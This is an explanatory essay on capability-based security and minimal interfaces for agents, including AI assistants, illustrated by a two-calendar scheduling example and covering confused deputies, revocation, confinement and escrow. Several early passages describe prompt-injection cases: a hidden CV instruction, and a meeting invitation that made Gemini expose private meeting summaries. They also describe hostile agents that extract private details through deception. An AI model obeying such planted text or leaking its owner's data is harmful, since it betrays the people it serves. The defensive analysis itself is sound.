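# Minimal verified interfaces and capability-based security for agents that must interact

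## Why every way to trade is also a way to attack

Two parties who want to trade, or only to talk, must each accept input from the other, such as an offer, a question, a file or a date. Computer security is largely the study of what happens when that input is hostile. For decades the parties were people and the programs they ran. Now they also include AI assistants that read mail, keep calendars and bargain for their owners. These assistants face the same problem, because the channel that carries an offer can also carry an attack.

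Engineers have two broad responses. One is a minimal verified interface, which accepts only the messages the job needs and handles them with code that has been proved correct. The other is capability-based security, which lets an agent act on a thing only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. In practice, engineers combine the two with several other methods, all of which use the same few terms.

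### The vocabulary

An agent here is a program, AI system or digital mind that acts for itself or for an owner and deals with others whose aims may differ. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, gives a narrower working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The broader sense is more useful for this subject because a simple trading script and a language model that books flights are exposed to attack in much the same way.

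An interface is the set of messages and requests through which one agent can affect another. At a bank teller's window, for example, customers can pass slips and cash and ask for a balance, but they cannot reach the cash drawer.

The attack surface is every part of a system that input from an outsider can reach, and it is often much larger than the interface looks. A letter enters a house through one slot in the door, then reaches whoever opens it and, if that person follows its instructions, the family bank account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *attack surface* more narrowly, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

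The trusted computing base consists of the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes hardware, firmware and software. For a safe-deposit box, the base is the lock, the vault door and the clerk who checks identities, but not the carpet. "Trusted" here means only that the guarantee depends on the component, so a designer wants the base to be as small as possible. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann apply this point to very capable AI systems in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They argue that such systems will be limited only by the mechanisms that others use to hold interactions to agreed rules, and that those mechanisms are no more secure than the platforms they run on.

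A parser is code that checks whether an input is valid and turns it into a data structure. For example, the parser in an online booking form accepts "14 March" and rejects "31 February". Hostile input reaches the parser before it reaches almost any other code.

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. A tester might try a calendar program on ten thousand calendars and find no double booking, but a proof covers every possible calendar, provided that the specification defines a double booking the way the owner would.

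A sandbox is an environment that limits what code can reach, even when an attacker controls the code. A script on a web page can redraw the page, but the browser stops it from reading files on the visitor's disk. NIST's *Sandbox* entry lists the file system and the network as the resources usually blocked.

Prompt injection is text within a language model's input that makes the model pursue someone else's task. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve the candidate. The software may obey the line instead of treating it as part of the document. Developers train models to resist this and build detectors for it, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that all such measures try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a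 technology that inherently has none. A language model can't reject malformed input as a date parser can, because any text is legitimate input to it.

### Theft, control and deception

An interface can bring three kinds of harm to the agent behind it.

The other party may take private information, such as a password, a price limit, or the name of a clinic in a calendar entry. Information can also leak without an attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent with access to sensitive files can give a summary to an agent with fewer rights, and the summary reveals what the access rules were protecting.

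The other party may instead take control of the agent and use the owner's powers for its own ends. The harm depends on what those powers are. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the same injected text may do little to a tightly sandboxed agent but cause a data breach when the agent has stored credentials and broad access to the file system.

The other party may also mislead the agent without breaking any rule, as when a used-car seller falsely mentions another buyer coming at noon. Each message is well formed, the agent stays within its permissions, and no secret gets out, but the owner still ends up with a bad bargain. NIST's definition of an attack surface easily covers theft and control, but it covers deception only if telling a lie counts as causing an effect on a system. Most defensive tools are designed to stop attackers who must get past a barrier.

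One kind of harm can enable another. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports a case, since fixed by Google, in which control of an assistant enabled theft. Text planted in a meeting invitation led Gemini to expose summaries of the recipient's private meetings. Deception can also enable theft. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) studies leaks from personal assistants when the adversary cannot see or alter the assistant's memory or instructions. The adversary can only make requests, and gets information by misleading the assistant about what is proper to share. The study treats prompt injection separately because an injection that overturns the assistant's plan can make it hand over the information without ever calling the modules meant to protect it, so a defence against bad judgement may give no protection against a takeover.

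Influence is not suspect in itself. A message that could never change what its receiver does would not be worth sending, and in every successful negotiation both parties change each other's behaviour. The problem is exploitation, which is influence that makes an agent act against its own interests, or against its owner's if it acts for one.

Negotiation theory offers a partial test for when influence becomes an attack, based on the zone of possible agreement, the set of outcomes that both parties could plausibly accept. In a sale, the zone runs from the lowest price the seller would take to the highest the buyer would pay. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100. If the seller talks the buyer's agent up from 60 to 80, that is influence, and the buyer is still better off than with no deal. If the agent agrees to 110, the buyer is worse off than with no deal. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*,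 which tests how well AI assistants stand up for their users, builds its tasks around this zone.

Inside the zone, exploitation is harder to judge. If a seller gets 95 by inventing a rival bidder, the buyer still gains a little, but most people would still call that exploitation, because a buyer that knew the truth would have held out for a lower price. So the test must consider both the size of the gain and whether the agent would have made the same choice had it known that the bidder did not exist, which is hard for the agent to find out.

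### Two calendars and one meeting

In a small example, Ana and Ben each have an agent, and the two agents must find one hour next week when their owners can meet. The working week has forty one-hour slots, and each calendar is private. Some slots are free, some hold things that Ana or Ben could move with some inconvenience, and others hold things that cannot move. Most entries also include a reason that should stay private.

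*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) already uses a task of this kind, in which five agents schedule a stream of three-participant meetings over sixteen slots. Each occupied slot has a private description, and most have a penalty for rescheduling, which only the owner's agent can see.

Ana's agent must reveal at least the agreed time. If the two settle on Wednesday at ten, Ben learns that Ana could manage Wednesday at ten, and no protocol can hide that. Whether the agent reveals anything more depends on the choice of protocol. Among the reference protocols that Zou and colleagues run without any language model, the one that reveals the most tells the meeting's organizer how inconvenient every slot is, and the organizer then picks the least inconvenient hour for the group. Another sends only the status of each proposal, slot by slot. A further protocol has an adjustable balance between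 privacy and convenience. With more weight on privacy, agents offer fewer slots and leak less, but they often settle on less convenient times.

To compare such schemes, the researchers measure how far an observer's beliefs have moved. Before any message, the observer gives each slot of the other calendar an even chance of being occupied. Afterwards the leakage is

$$\sum_{k} \left| b_k - 0.5 \right|$$

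where $b_k$ is the observer's new estimate that slot $k$ is taken. A slot about which the observer has learned nothing adds zero, and a slot known for certain adds a half. In Ana's week of forty slots, complete exposure would score 20. The measure covers when Ana is busy and leaves out why, so the researchers audit leaked descriptions separately. That is a sensible division, because agents may need to share availability in order to schedule anything, whereas the reason behind a busy slot never helps to solve the problem. Saying less is not free, all the same: an agent that keeps quiet about its costs can leave the others unable to share the burden fairly.

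Ana's agent must also read proposals and replies written by a party it does not control, and act on claims it cannot check. If Ben's agent reports that Ben is busy all Monday, Ana's agent has nothing to compare the report with. It does not need to let Ben's agent write in Ana's calendar. In CalBench, each agent changes only its own calendar, and the surrounding software checks that everyone has entered the meeting in the same slot. Ana's agent does not strictly need to accept free text either, because a day, an hour and a yes or no are enough to fix a meeting. But they are not enough when Ben wants to say that Monday would work if they met near the station.

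If Ben's agent is hostile, it can propose slot after slot with no intention of meeting and infer Ana's schedule for the week from the refusals. It can ask why Thursday is so important. It can send a malformed date to exploit a bug in the parser, or put text in the invitation that Ana's agent might mistake for an instruction. It can also send a valid message that falsely says Ben is free only on Friday at five. Microsoft Research's work includes several of these kinds of requestors, some seeking calendar details and some pushing for times the user does not want, and current models often yield to them. Even its honest requestors have preferences that exactly reverse the user's, so the best slot for one side is the worst for the other.

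A good agent also does some of this. In a calendar task that *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) adapts from the same benchmark, an agent must find out how flexible the other side is while steering the talk towards its owner's preferred slot. Ana would want her own agent to do that. A diligent negotiator and a snoop might use the same words to ask whether Thursday could move.

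Practitioners commonly warn against giving an AI agent the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal to forbid any one agent from having all three at once, and concedes that the restriction may make agents less useful. Ana's agent has all three from the first message, since it reads a private calendar, reads what Ben's agent sends, and replies. It needs all three to arrange the meeting, unless somebody divides the job among several components.

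### The composition problem

The general problem is older than AI assistants. Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), starts from the fact that people combine separately written programs so that they can cooperate, but the programs may instead "destructively interfere in unanticipated ways". Miller likens a program to a plan. Whoever writes a plan makes assumptions about the situation in which it will unfold, and another party's plan can break those assumptions. For example, Ana's agent may assume that the text in an invitation describes a meeting, and a hostile invitation works by making that assumption false.

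Miller wanted to allow the interactions that cooperation needs while minimizing destructive interference, even when some programs are malicious and the machines they run on may be too. His dissertation uses a game of Solitaire to show how far ordinary computers were from this. The game needs some processor time and memory, a window to draw in, the player's clicks and one file for the score. The operating systems of the day let it do anything the player could, including deleting any file and reading all the mail. The alternative was to run it as an applet, which had so few powers that it could not save the score. Sandboxes allowed something in between, but their permissions were often fixed at launch, before anyone knew what the program would need.

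Miller writes that a corrupted Solitaire with only the powers it needs would be an annoyance but not a threat. It might refuse to let you play, or lie about your score. That is plainly right for a card game, but restricting a program's powers doesn't stop it from lying. If the program is an agent that reports which hours Ben has free, a false report may be all the attack requires.

Miller held that conventional systems force a choice between usefulness and safety, and that better design could avoid much of this tradeoff. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues are less optimistic about agents built on language models. They argue that such agents need free-form communication to handle tasks nobody specified in advance, but that it also makes new threats possible. A protocol that can carry only a day, an hour and a yes or no leaves little room for attack, but it is also of little use to Ana and Ben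 once they need to do more than fix a time. This raises the question of whether agents can interact richly while exposing little to attackers.

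## Capabilities: references that carry authority

Miller's Solitaire game could read its player's mail because the operating system checked only whose program it was. In a capability system, a reference to a thing is all the permission a program needs to act on it, so the system doesn't check whose program it is.

### Naming and permitting in one step

In 1966 two MIT researchers, Dennis and Van Horn, introduced the word "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. A few older machines already addressed memory in a similar way, as Levy recounts in *Early Capability Architectures* (1984). Dennis and Van Horn were designing the core of a computer for many simultaneous users, whose computations had to share memory and files without damaging one another. They gave each computation a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one object and specifies what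 the computation may do with it. For a block of memory, the options are execute, read, read and execute, read and write, or all three. The entry also records whether the computation owns the object and can therefore delete it or grant it to others.

A program uses a capability by giving its position on the program's capability list. The program can't forge an entry because only the supervisor, the core of the system, can change the list. File paths lack this protection. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) points out that anyone can type any path, so a path can identify a file but can't safely serve as permission to open it.

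Mainstream operating systems therefore keep permissions separately, in an access control list for each file that records who may do what with it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and C-lists are not equivalent, although textbooks often present them as the columns and rows of one table, with a column for each file and a row for each user or program. The table shows only who has access at one moment, and leaves out how access changes and how programs refer to files. A capability points from the program to the file, whereas an access list points from the file to its users, so a program needs some other way to name the file. The keeper of an access list must also know the name of everyone on it, which is practical for people's accounts but not for processes that come and go by the thousand. Access-list systems therefore tend to give rights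 to accounts, and any program that a person starts receives all of that person's rights. Phones commonly narrow this to one set of rights per app.

Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for power that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that has no lock and opens by itself whenever the right person walks up, so that person never has to choose which key to present.

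Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program `cp` two names. `cp` has to open the files itself, and because the names could refer to any files, it must be able to read and write every file that its user can. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the same copy, but the command shell opens both files first and passes `cat` two open connections. `cat` needs no other access to do the job, although an ordinary Unix system gives it the rest of the user's access anyway. According to the paper, capability systems differ from ordinary ones mainly in removing the first style, since the second is already everywhere.

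### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The standard case against ambient authority comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which Hardy calls a nearly true story. In the late 1970s Hardy worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler stored in a directory named SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

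SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing information. A customer learned its name and gave that name to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because of the compiler's license, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The operating system applied its rule correctly, and the compiler wrote the output where the customer had asked. Hardy observes that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when written and became wrong when the staff later granted the license. There was also no obvious check to add. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. Refusing BILL by name would have left the other sensitive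 files exposed.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to state whether it was acting on its own authority or the customer's. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some forms of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler was a deputy for two parties and couldn't keep their authority apart. The operating system combined the name a customer supplied with the permission the staff had supplied. A capability keeps the name and the permission together. The staff give the compiler a capability for STAT when they install it, and each customer who wants debugging output passes it a capability for the output file. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second. Customers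 have no capability for BILL, so they can't direct the output there, and the compiler doesn't need to inspect any names.

The same confusion is common on the web. Habitat Chronicles counts clickjacking, many injection attacks and cross-site request forgery as confused-deputy problems. In a cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a second site, which accepts it because the visitor is logged in there. Capabilities make this mistake easier to avoid but don't rule it out. Miller and colleagues note that a program that holds separate keys but tries them all until one fits can become a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler did.

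### How references spread

Later work merged capabilities with object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of many small objects that send one another messages. Each object combines code with some private state. In the object-capability model, a reference to an object is a capability for it, and objects can affect one another only by sending messages along references. Objects in this literature have human names, so Alice, Bob and Carol are pieces of software here.

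Miller lists every way in which Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol:

- By initial conditions: Bob already has the reference when the analysis begins.
- By parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to her.
- By endowment: Alice, who has a reference to Carol, creates Bob and builds that reference into him.
- By introduction: Alice has references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol.

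These rules limit how far access can spread. Suppose a system starts as two groups of objects with no references between them. An introduction needs an Alice who can already reach both Bob and Carol, so all three must already be in the same group. Parenthood and endowment add a new object to its creator's group. So no step can join the two groups, however long the system runs and whatever code the objects contain. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If a few objects do bridge the groups, everything that passes between the groups depends on what those objects do.

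The argument holds only if objects have no other way to interact, which many programming languages don't guarantee. In C++ a program can turn an arbitrary number into a pointer and so forge a reference. Ordinary Java has variables that any object of a class can change, which lets objects communicate without holding references to each other. Some historical designs, including the Cal-TSS operating system according to Miller, also left out the condition that Alice must have access to Bob before she can give him anything. Without that condition, the two groups could merge.

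These limits don't apply to plain data. Miller writes that anyone who can work out a number can have it, whether the number is 7 or somebody's private key. A capability can control whether Ben's agent queries Ana's calendar, but it cannot restrict information the agent has already learned.

### Read-only and revocable references

A bare reference gives complete and permanent access. Alice will often want to give Bob less than that, so she passes on a weaker version of the capability she holds. This is called attenuation. She can do it by placing an ordinary object in front of the real one, without any special operating system feature.

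Suppose Alice has a reference to a calendar object that accepts two kinds of message, one to read a slot and one to change it. She creates a small wrapper and endows it with her reference. The wrapper passes on read messages and returns the answers, but it has no code for changing anything. Alice then gives Bob a reference to the wrapper. Bob can ask about Thursday at ten, but he can't change it. He can't bypass the wrapper, because its reference to the calendar is part of its private state. Miller treats all restricted access this way, so "read-only access to a file" means full access to a different object that answers only queries.

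If Alice wants Bob to use Carol only for a while, she can use a pattern that lets her withdraw access later. Miller credits this pattern to Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*.

1. Alice creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a gate. They share one variable, which records whether access is on, and it starts as on.
2. She gives Bob the forwarder in place of Carol, and keeps the gate.
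3. When Bob sends the forwarder a message, it checks the variable. If access is on, it passes the message to Carol and returns her reply, so Bob can use it just as he would use Carol.
4. To end the arrangement, Alice tells the gate to switch the variable off. From then on, every message to the forwarder produces an error.

If Bob has already passed his access to Ted, Ted loses it too, because Bob could only pass on the forwarder.

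The pattern fails if Carol answers one of Bob's messages with a direct reference to herself, because Bob can then bypass the forwarder. The read-only wrapper has a similar weakness if the calendar answers a query with a reference to an entry that Bob can edit. Miller's remedy is a *membrane*, a forwarder that inspects everything passing through it in either direction and wraps each reference in a new forwarder controlled by the same gate. Bob and Carol can then be separated even if both try to stay in contact. The membrane lets plain data through unwrapped, since nobody can revoke what Bob or Carol has already learned.

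More elaborate arrangements, including the escrow and trade of exclusive rights, use the same kind of intermediate object.

### Permission and authority

Once Alice has given Bob a forwarder to Carol, Bob's messages reach Carol even though he holds no reference to her. Whether he "has access" to her is unclear, because the word can mean either of two things that Miller distinguishes. *Permission* is what a program may do directly with the references it holds. *Authority* is the set of effects it can cause, either directly or through other programs that act on its messages.

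In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to the Unix password file and Bob doesn't. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever text he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without permission to do it. His authority comes partly from the arrangement of references and partly from how Alice behaves.

That makes authority hard to calculate. Let EA be the authority that programs will eventually have, listed as pairs such as "Bob can affect Carol". Nobody can compute EA in practice, since it depends on everything the programs will do. An analyst can compute a larger set, TA, from the topology of the references alone, by assuming that every program does anything it is able to do. Between them lies BA, which also takes into account the known behaviour of some of the programs:

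$$\text{EA} \subseteq \text{BA} \subseteq \text{TA}$$

If "Bob can affect Carol" is missing from TA, it is also missing from EA, and Alice can rely on that. But TA contains too much, including the possibility that Alice's forwarder will hand Bob a direct reference to Carol, which she wrote it never to do. BA leaves that possibility out because Alice has read the forwarder's code. Miller thinks a sensible analyst assumes the worst about strangers' programs and reasons about the behaviour of the few programs she relies on.

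Analyzing permissions alone can mislead even when everybody behaves well. Miller discusses a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use an object that an attacker has compromised. If Alice has carefully given Bob only a revocable forwarder, Bob won't be on the list. Miller's thesis left these ideas informal. Ten years later, *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formally defined them in a small object-oriented calculus.

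### Whether a right can leak

Before Alice grants a right, she wants to know whether someone she doesn't trust could end up with it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether an algorithm could always determine this.

Their model is the table of subjects and objects and a finite set of commands for changing it. A command first checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they all do, it performs a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it. If the owner's cell contains "own", the command enters "read" in the friend's cell. A command leaks a right when it enters that right in a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it.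 Since an owner can always give rights away, the analyst first removes from the table any subjects she trusts not to do so.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. They showed how to make a protection system imitate any Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and the machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the machine's position. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that tests for one state and one symbol, replaces them, and moves the right for the state to a neighbouring subject. When the machine runs off the used part of the tape, a command creates a new subject. At most one command applies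 at any time, so the table goes through the same steps as the machine. The right for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and it was already known that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

Without commands that create new subjects or objects, the table can't grow and the question becomes decidable, but it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation. They cautioned that this result has limited use, because such a system cannot create a file and record its owner in one command. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected the complexity proof for that case, which wrongly treats these systems as monotonic.

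Harrison and colleagues noted that their main theorem does not prevent anyone from establishing whether a particular protection system is safe, though people often read it that way. They compared it to the result that no algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, even though people regularly prove particular grammars unambiguous. Miller and Shapiro more usefully say that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for changing permissions that make safety undecidable, so a designer should choose rules that don't.

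*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) studies a set of rules that avoids the problem. Its take-grant model is a graph in which an arrow from one node to another carries rights. If Alice holds the "take" right over Bob, she can acquire any right that Bob has. If she holds the "grant" right over Bob, she can give him any right that she has. Subjects can also create new nodes and remove their own rights. For this model, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the starting graph whether a right can reach a given subject, even though subjects can create any number of new nodes.

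Lipton and Snyder gave up the freedom to write commands. In the 1976 model, a designer can make a change depend on any combination of rights, so a command can encode "in this state, reading this symbol". In the take-grant model, the same few rules apply to every system and only the starting graph varies, so the model can express far fewer policies. The object-capability rules involve a similar trade-off. They also fix how references can move, which allows an analyst to bound their spread by following arrows.

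The take-grant answer covers what could happen if everybody cooperated, and rights can then move in unexpected directions. Suppose Alice holds "take" over Bob and can read a file, while Bob has no rights over Alice. Bob can still gain the right to read the file if Alice helps. He creates a new node over which he has both take and grant. Alice takes the grant right over that node from Bob, and uses it to give the node her right to read the file. Bob then takes that right from the node. This fails if Alice won't help. Snyder therefore analysed when somebody can steal a right, and how many subjects must conspire to pass one along, in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980).

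### Revocation and confinement

Critics have long claimed that capabilities can't be revoked and can't confine an untrusted program. Miller and colleagues quote both claims from research papers up to 2001 and reject them.

On revocation, Miller and Shapiro concede that once Bob holds a capability, nobody else can remove it from his list. But Alice can give him a forwarder and later switch it off, which leaves him with a capability that does nothing. Karger worried that long chains of forwarders would slow a system down and proposed storing the result of following the chain, which the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS both did. Forwarders work only if Alice plans ahead. If she has already given Bob a direct reference to Carol, a forwarder won't help, and Miller and Shapiro accept that she can't take away rights an independent party already has.

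A capability system can stop one program, Alice, from giving anything to another, Bob, by never connecting them, because an object can pass a reference only along a reference it already has. Miller and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that capabilities can't confine programs, since two programs able to exchange references can share all their capabilities without the system's consent. They blame the mistake on the popular comparison of capabilities to keys, which people can copy and hand to anyone they meet.

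Miller and Shapiro explain how to confine a program by comparing it to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer can safely type in private figures because no wires come out of the box. In software, the manufacturer, Max, supplies only the calculator's code, in a package that the customer, Cassie, can recognize as containing only data. Cassie starts the program herself and decides which references it begins with. The program can't communicate with Max or with a second copy of itself unless she provides a connection. KeyKOS confined programs this way in the 1980s, and in 2000 Shapiro and Weber published a formal verification of EROS's confinement mechanism. The seL4 operating-system kernel, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, is also based on capabilities.

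This is a good answer to the claim that confinement is impossible, but it covers a narrower problem than the one agents usually face. Cassie can confine the calculator because it starts under her control. If Max instead offers a calculation service already running on his website, she can't tell what else it is connected to. Ben's agent has the same problem when it writes to Ana's. For such cases, Miller and Shapiro suggest an arena where each party sends in a program to represent it, and the arena's owner admits only programs that arrive without outside connections. Ben would have to agree to this arrangement. The guarantee also covers only overt communication, which uses references and messages, so a confined program might still signal to the outside through the timing of its actions.

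### A deputy that is allowed to do what it is asked

Hardy's compiler did harm because the operating system matched a customer's file name with the staff's permission. Now suppose Ana deliberately gives her agent a capability for her calendar and another for sending messages to Ben. Ben's agent writes that it needs to understand why Thursday is impossible, and Ana's agent looks up the reason, a medical appointment, and sends it. It uses the right calendar and channel, and neither authority is ambient. Capabilities remove the confusion about which file Hardy's compiler was writing to, but Ana's agent is mistaken about whether to send the reason at all.

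Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and say that a deputy must keep track of the purpose for which it holds each authority. A conventional program can do that by using separate variables for the statistics file and the customer's file. An agent built on a language model has to judge from the conversation, half of which Ben writes, whether his request fits the purpose for which Ana granted access.

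In Miller's distinction between permission and authority, Bob has authority over the password file if Alice can write to it and writes whatever he asks, even if he has no permission to write to it himself. Similarly, if anyone who can send text to Ana's agent can persuade it to read out calendar entries, they all have authority over those entries, whatever their permissions. The calendar invitation that led Google's Gemini to expose private meetings worked this way, since Gemini had legitimate access to those meetings.

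To get a tighter bound than TA, Ana would need to know how her agent behaves when a hostile party is writing to it. She can learn this about a ten-line forwarder by reading its code, but not about a language model, so it is prudent to treat the model as a stranger's program and assume that it may do anything its references allow. Capabilities are still useful because she can choose those references. If the agent holds only a wrapper that answers "free" or "busy", Ben can't persuade it to reveal the medical appointment, because it never learns of it. However, the agent also can't use Ana's reasons for being busy, for instance to judge which appointment she would mind moving least.

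### Safe permissions that do harm together

Harm can also arise when no single grant looks wrong. The classic example is Boebert's 1984 argument, which Miller and colleagues retell. A system has two levels of secrecy, each with its own block of memory. Alice works at the low level and Bob at the high level. The rules are meant to let information move up but never down, so anyone may read at or below their own level and write at or above it. Bob can therefore read both blocks but write only to the high one, while Alice can write to both but read only the low one.

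Each of these permissions obeys the rules. But Alice can store her capability for writing to the low block in that same block. Bob, who may read the block, can then retrieve the capability and use it to copy secrets from the high block into the low one, where Alice can read them.

Boebert concluded that a pure capability system couldn't enforce the rules. Miller and colleagues answer that the attack works only if a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. Most capability systems keep the two apart, so the designer can let data cross between levels without letting capabilities cross. This defence fails in systems where a capability is just a string of bits, unless their designers take further measures. That exception matters for agents that communicate in text, because a secret link or password is also a string of bits, which an agent can include in any message.

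Keeping capabilities apart from data doesn't help when the data itself does the harm. As with the lethal trifecta, powers that are harmless alone become dangerous together. An agent that can read Ana's calendar and write to Ben can send him the calendar without acquiring any new right. A topology-only analysis catches this because it shows a path from the calendar through the agent to Ben, but it also flags every agent that could arrange the meeting.

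Dividing the work between two agents changes little if they can talk freely. If one can read the calendar and the other can write to Ben, together they can do as much as a single agent with both powers. Restricting the connection between them helps. Miller and Shapiro show such a restriction in their answer to Boebert, a few lines of code that they call a data diode. In their example, Cassie wants a low-level program to send information to a high-level one without receiving any back. She creates a variable that holds an integer, gives the low-level program an object that can only set it, and gives the high-level program an object that can only read it. Integers can pass only from the low-level program to the high-level one, and no capability can pass in either direction. Cassie can verify this by reading the diode's code, whatever the two programs contain.

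Ana could put something similar between the component that reads her calendar and the one that writes to Ben, and let only a yes or no through for each slot Ben proposes. The reasons behind her appointments would then stay private, though Ben could still work out her free hours by proposing every slot.

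## Exchanging and delegating rights without trust

When Alice passes Bob a reference to her calendar, she keeps a copy, and Bob can't tell who else has one. That makes the reference easy to share but hard to sell. Money has to work differently, because Alice hasn't paid Bob until the money is his and no longer hers. In the physical world, exclusive possession is the default and sharing takes legal work. Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh point out in *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (2013) that the reverse is true of software, where sharing is the default and exclusivity is hard to arrange.

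### The mint and its purses

*Capability-based Financial Instruments* (Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, 2000) builds a currency out of object references alone. Carol runs a mint, an object that can create purses containing any amount of her currency. A purse has a balance, can create an empty purse of the same currency, and can take a deposit from another purse. It also has a private function that lowers its balance. It provides this function only in a sealed box, which only a purse from the same mint can open.

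In the programmer dckc's transcription of the example, Alice starts with 1,000 units and Bob with none. Alice wants to buy something for 10 units.

1. Alice has her main purse create an empty one.
2. She tells the new purse to deposit 10 from the main purse. The new purse opens the main purse's sealed box and runs the function inside, which checks that the main purse has at least 10 and lowers its balance to 990. The new purse then raises its own balance to 10.
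3. Alice sends Bob the new purse along with her order.
4. Bob tells his own purse to deposit 10 from the purse he received. That purse drops to 0 and his rises to 10.
5. When his purse confirms the deposit, Bob delivers.

Step 4 protects Bob. The object Alice sent might be a fake, or a purse of some other currency. Even if it is genuine and holds 10, Alice may have kept a reference to it and could empty it a moment later. Bob doesn't need to investigate any of this, because if something is wrong, his deposit fails and he keeps his goods. The checks and balance changes happen in one uninterrupted operation, so Alice can't withdraw the money halfway through. Most versions of this bank depend on such an operation, although Tallon's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* describes one that doesn't.

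Alice can't lower Bob's balance, or even read it, because she has no reference to his purse. Bob collects the money himself. If he gave her his purse to pay into, she could empty it, since anyone who holds a purse can deposit its money into another. To let her pay in safely, he would have to give her a wrapper that only accepts deposits.

In *The Need for Capability Policies*, Drossopoulou and Noble (2013) restate six properties that the design is meant to have. Anyone with two purses of the same currency can move money between them. Nobody can affect the balance of a purse they don't have, and balances never go below zero. Only someone who holds the mint can change the total amount of its currency, and the mint can only increase that total. A report of a successful deposit can be trusted as much as the purse that received the money. They object that none of these properties is written down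 in the program. Adding a harmless-looking method that returned a purse's mint would let everyone with a purse create money.

Alice and Bob must therefore both trust Carol, who can inflate the currency whenever she likes. Alice also takes a risk that Bob doesn't, because she pays first and he may never deliver.

### Escrow

To remove that risk, both sides of the trade have to change hands together. Suppose Alice will give $10 for 7 of Bob's shares, which are units from a second mint and so are also held in purses. Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh add an escrow agent to handle the trade. Their code for the mint and the exchange is 42 lines long.

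Alice gives the agent two purses, one containing $10 and an empty one for shares. Bob also gives it two purses, one containing 7 shares and an empty one for dollars. The agent moves the $10 and the shares into new purses of its own. If both moves succeed before either party cancels, it deposits the dollars in Bob's empty purse and the shares in Alice's. Otherwise it returns each party's property.

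Either party could try to cheat in several ways:

- Alice may have less than $10, or empty her purse after handing it over. The agent's withdrawal then fails and Bob gets his shares back. The same happens in reverse if Bob has too few shares.
- Bob may stall and leave Alice's money tied up. She can cancel whenever she loses patience, and the exchange then promptly succeeds or fails.
- Alice may abuse the right to cancel. The agent acts on whichever comes first, the completed deposits or a cancellation, and she controls her own cancellation signal. If she could make it look like a success, the agent would release Bob's shares before she had paid. The code therefore treats anything that arrives by this route as a failure.
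- Alice may supply a fake purse. The agent has no prior knowledge of the money issuer, so it has to get its new purse through one of the parties. If it relied on Alice's purse alone, a fake could produce another fake that confirms deposits without receiving anything, and she would get the shares for nothing. If it relied on Bob's, he could pocket her $10. The agent instead checks that both parties' purses use the identical function for making new purses, as all genuine purses of one currency do.

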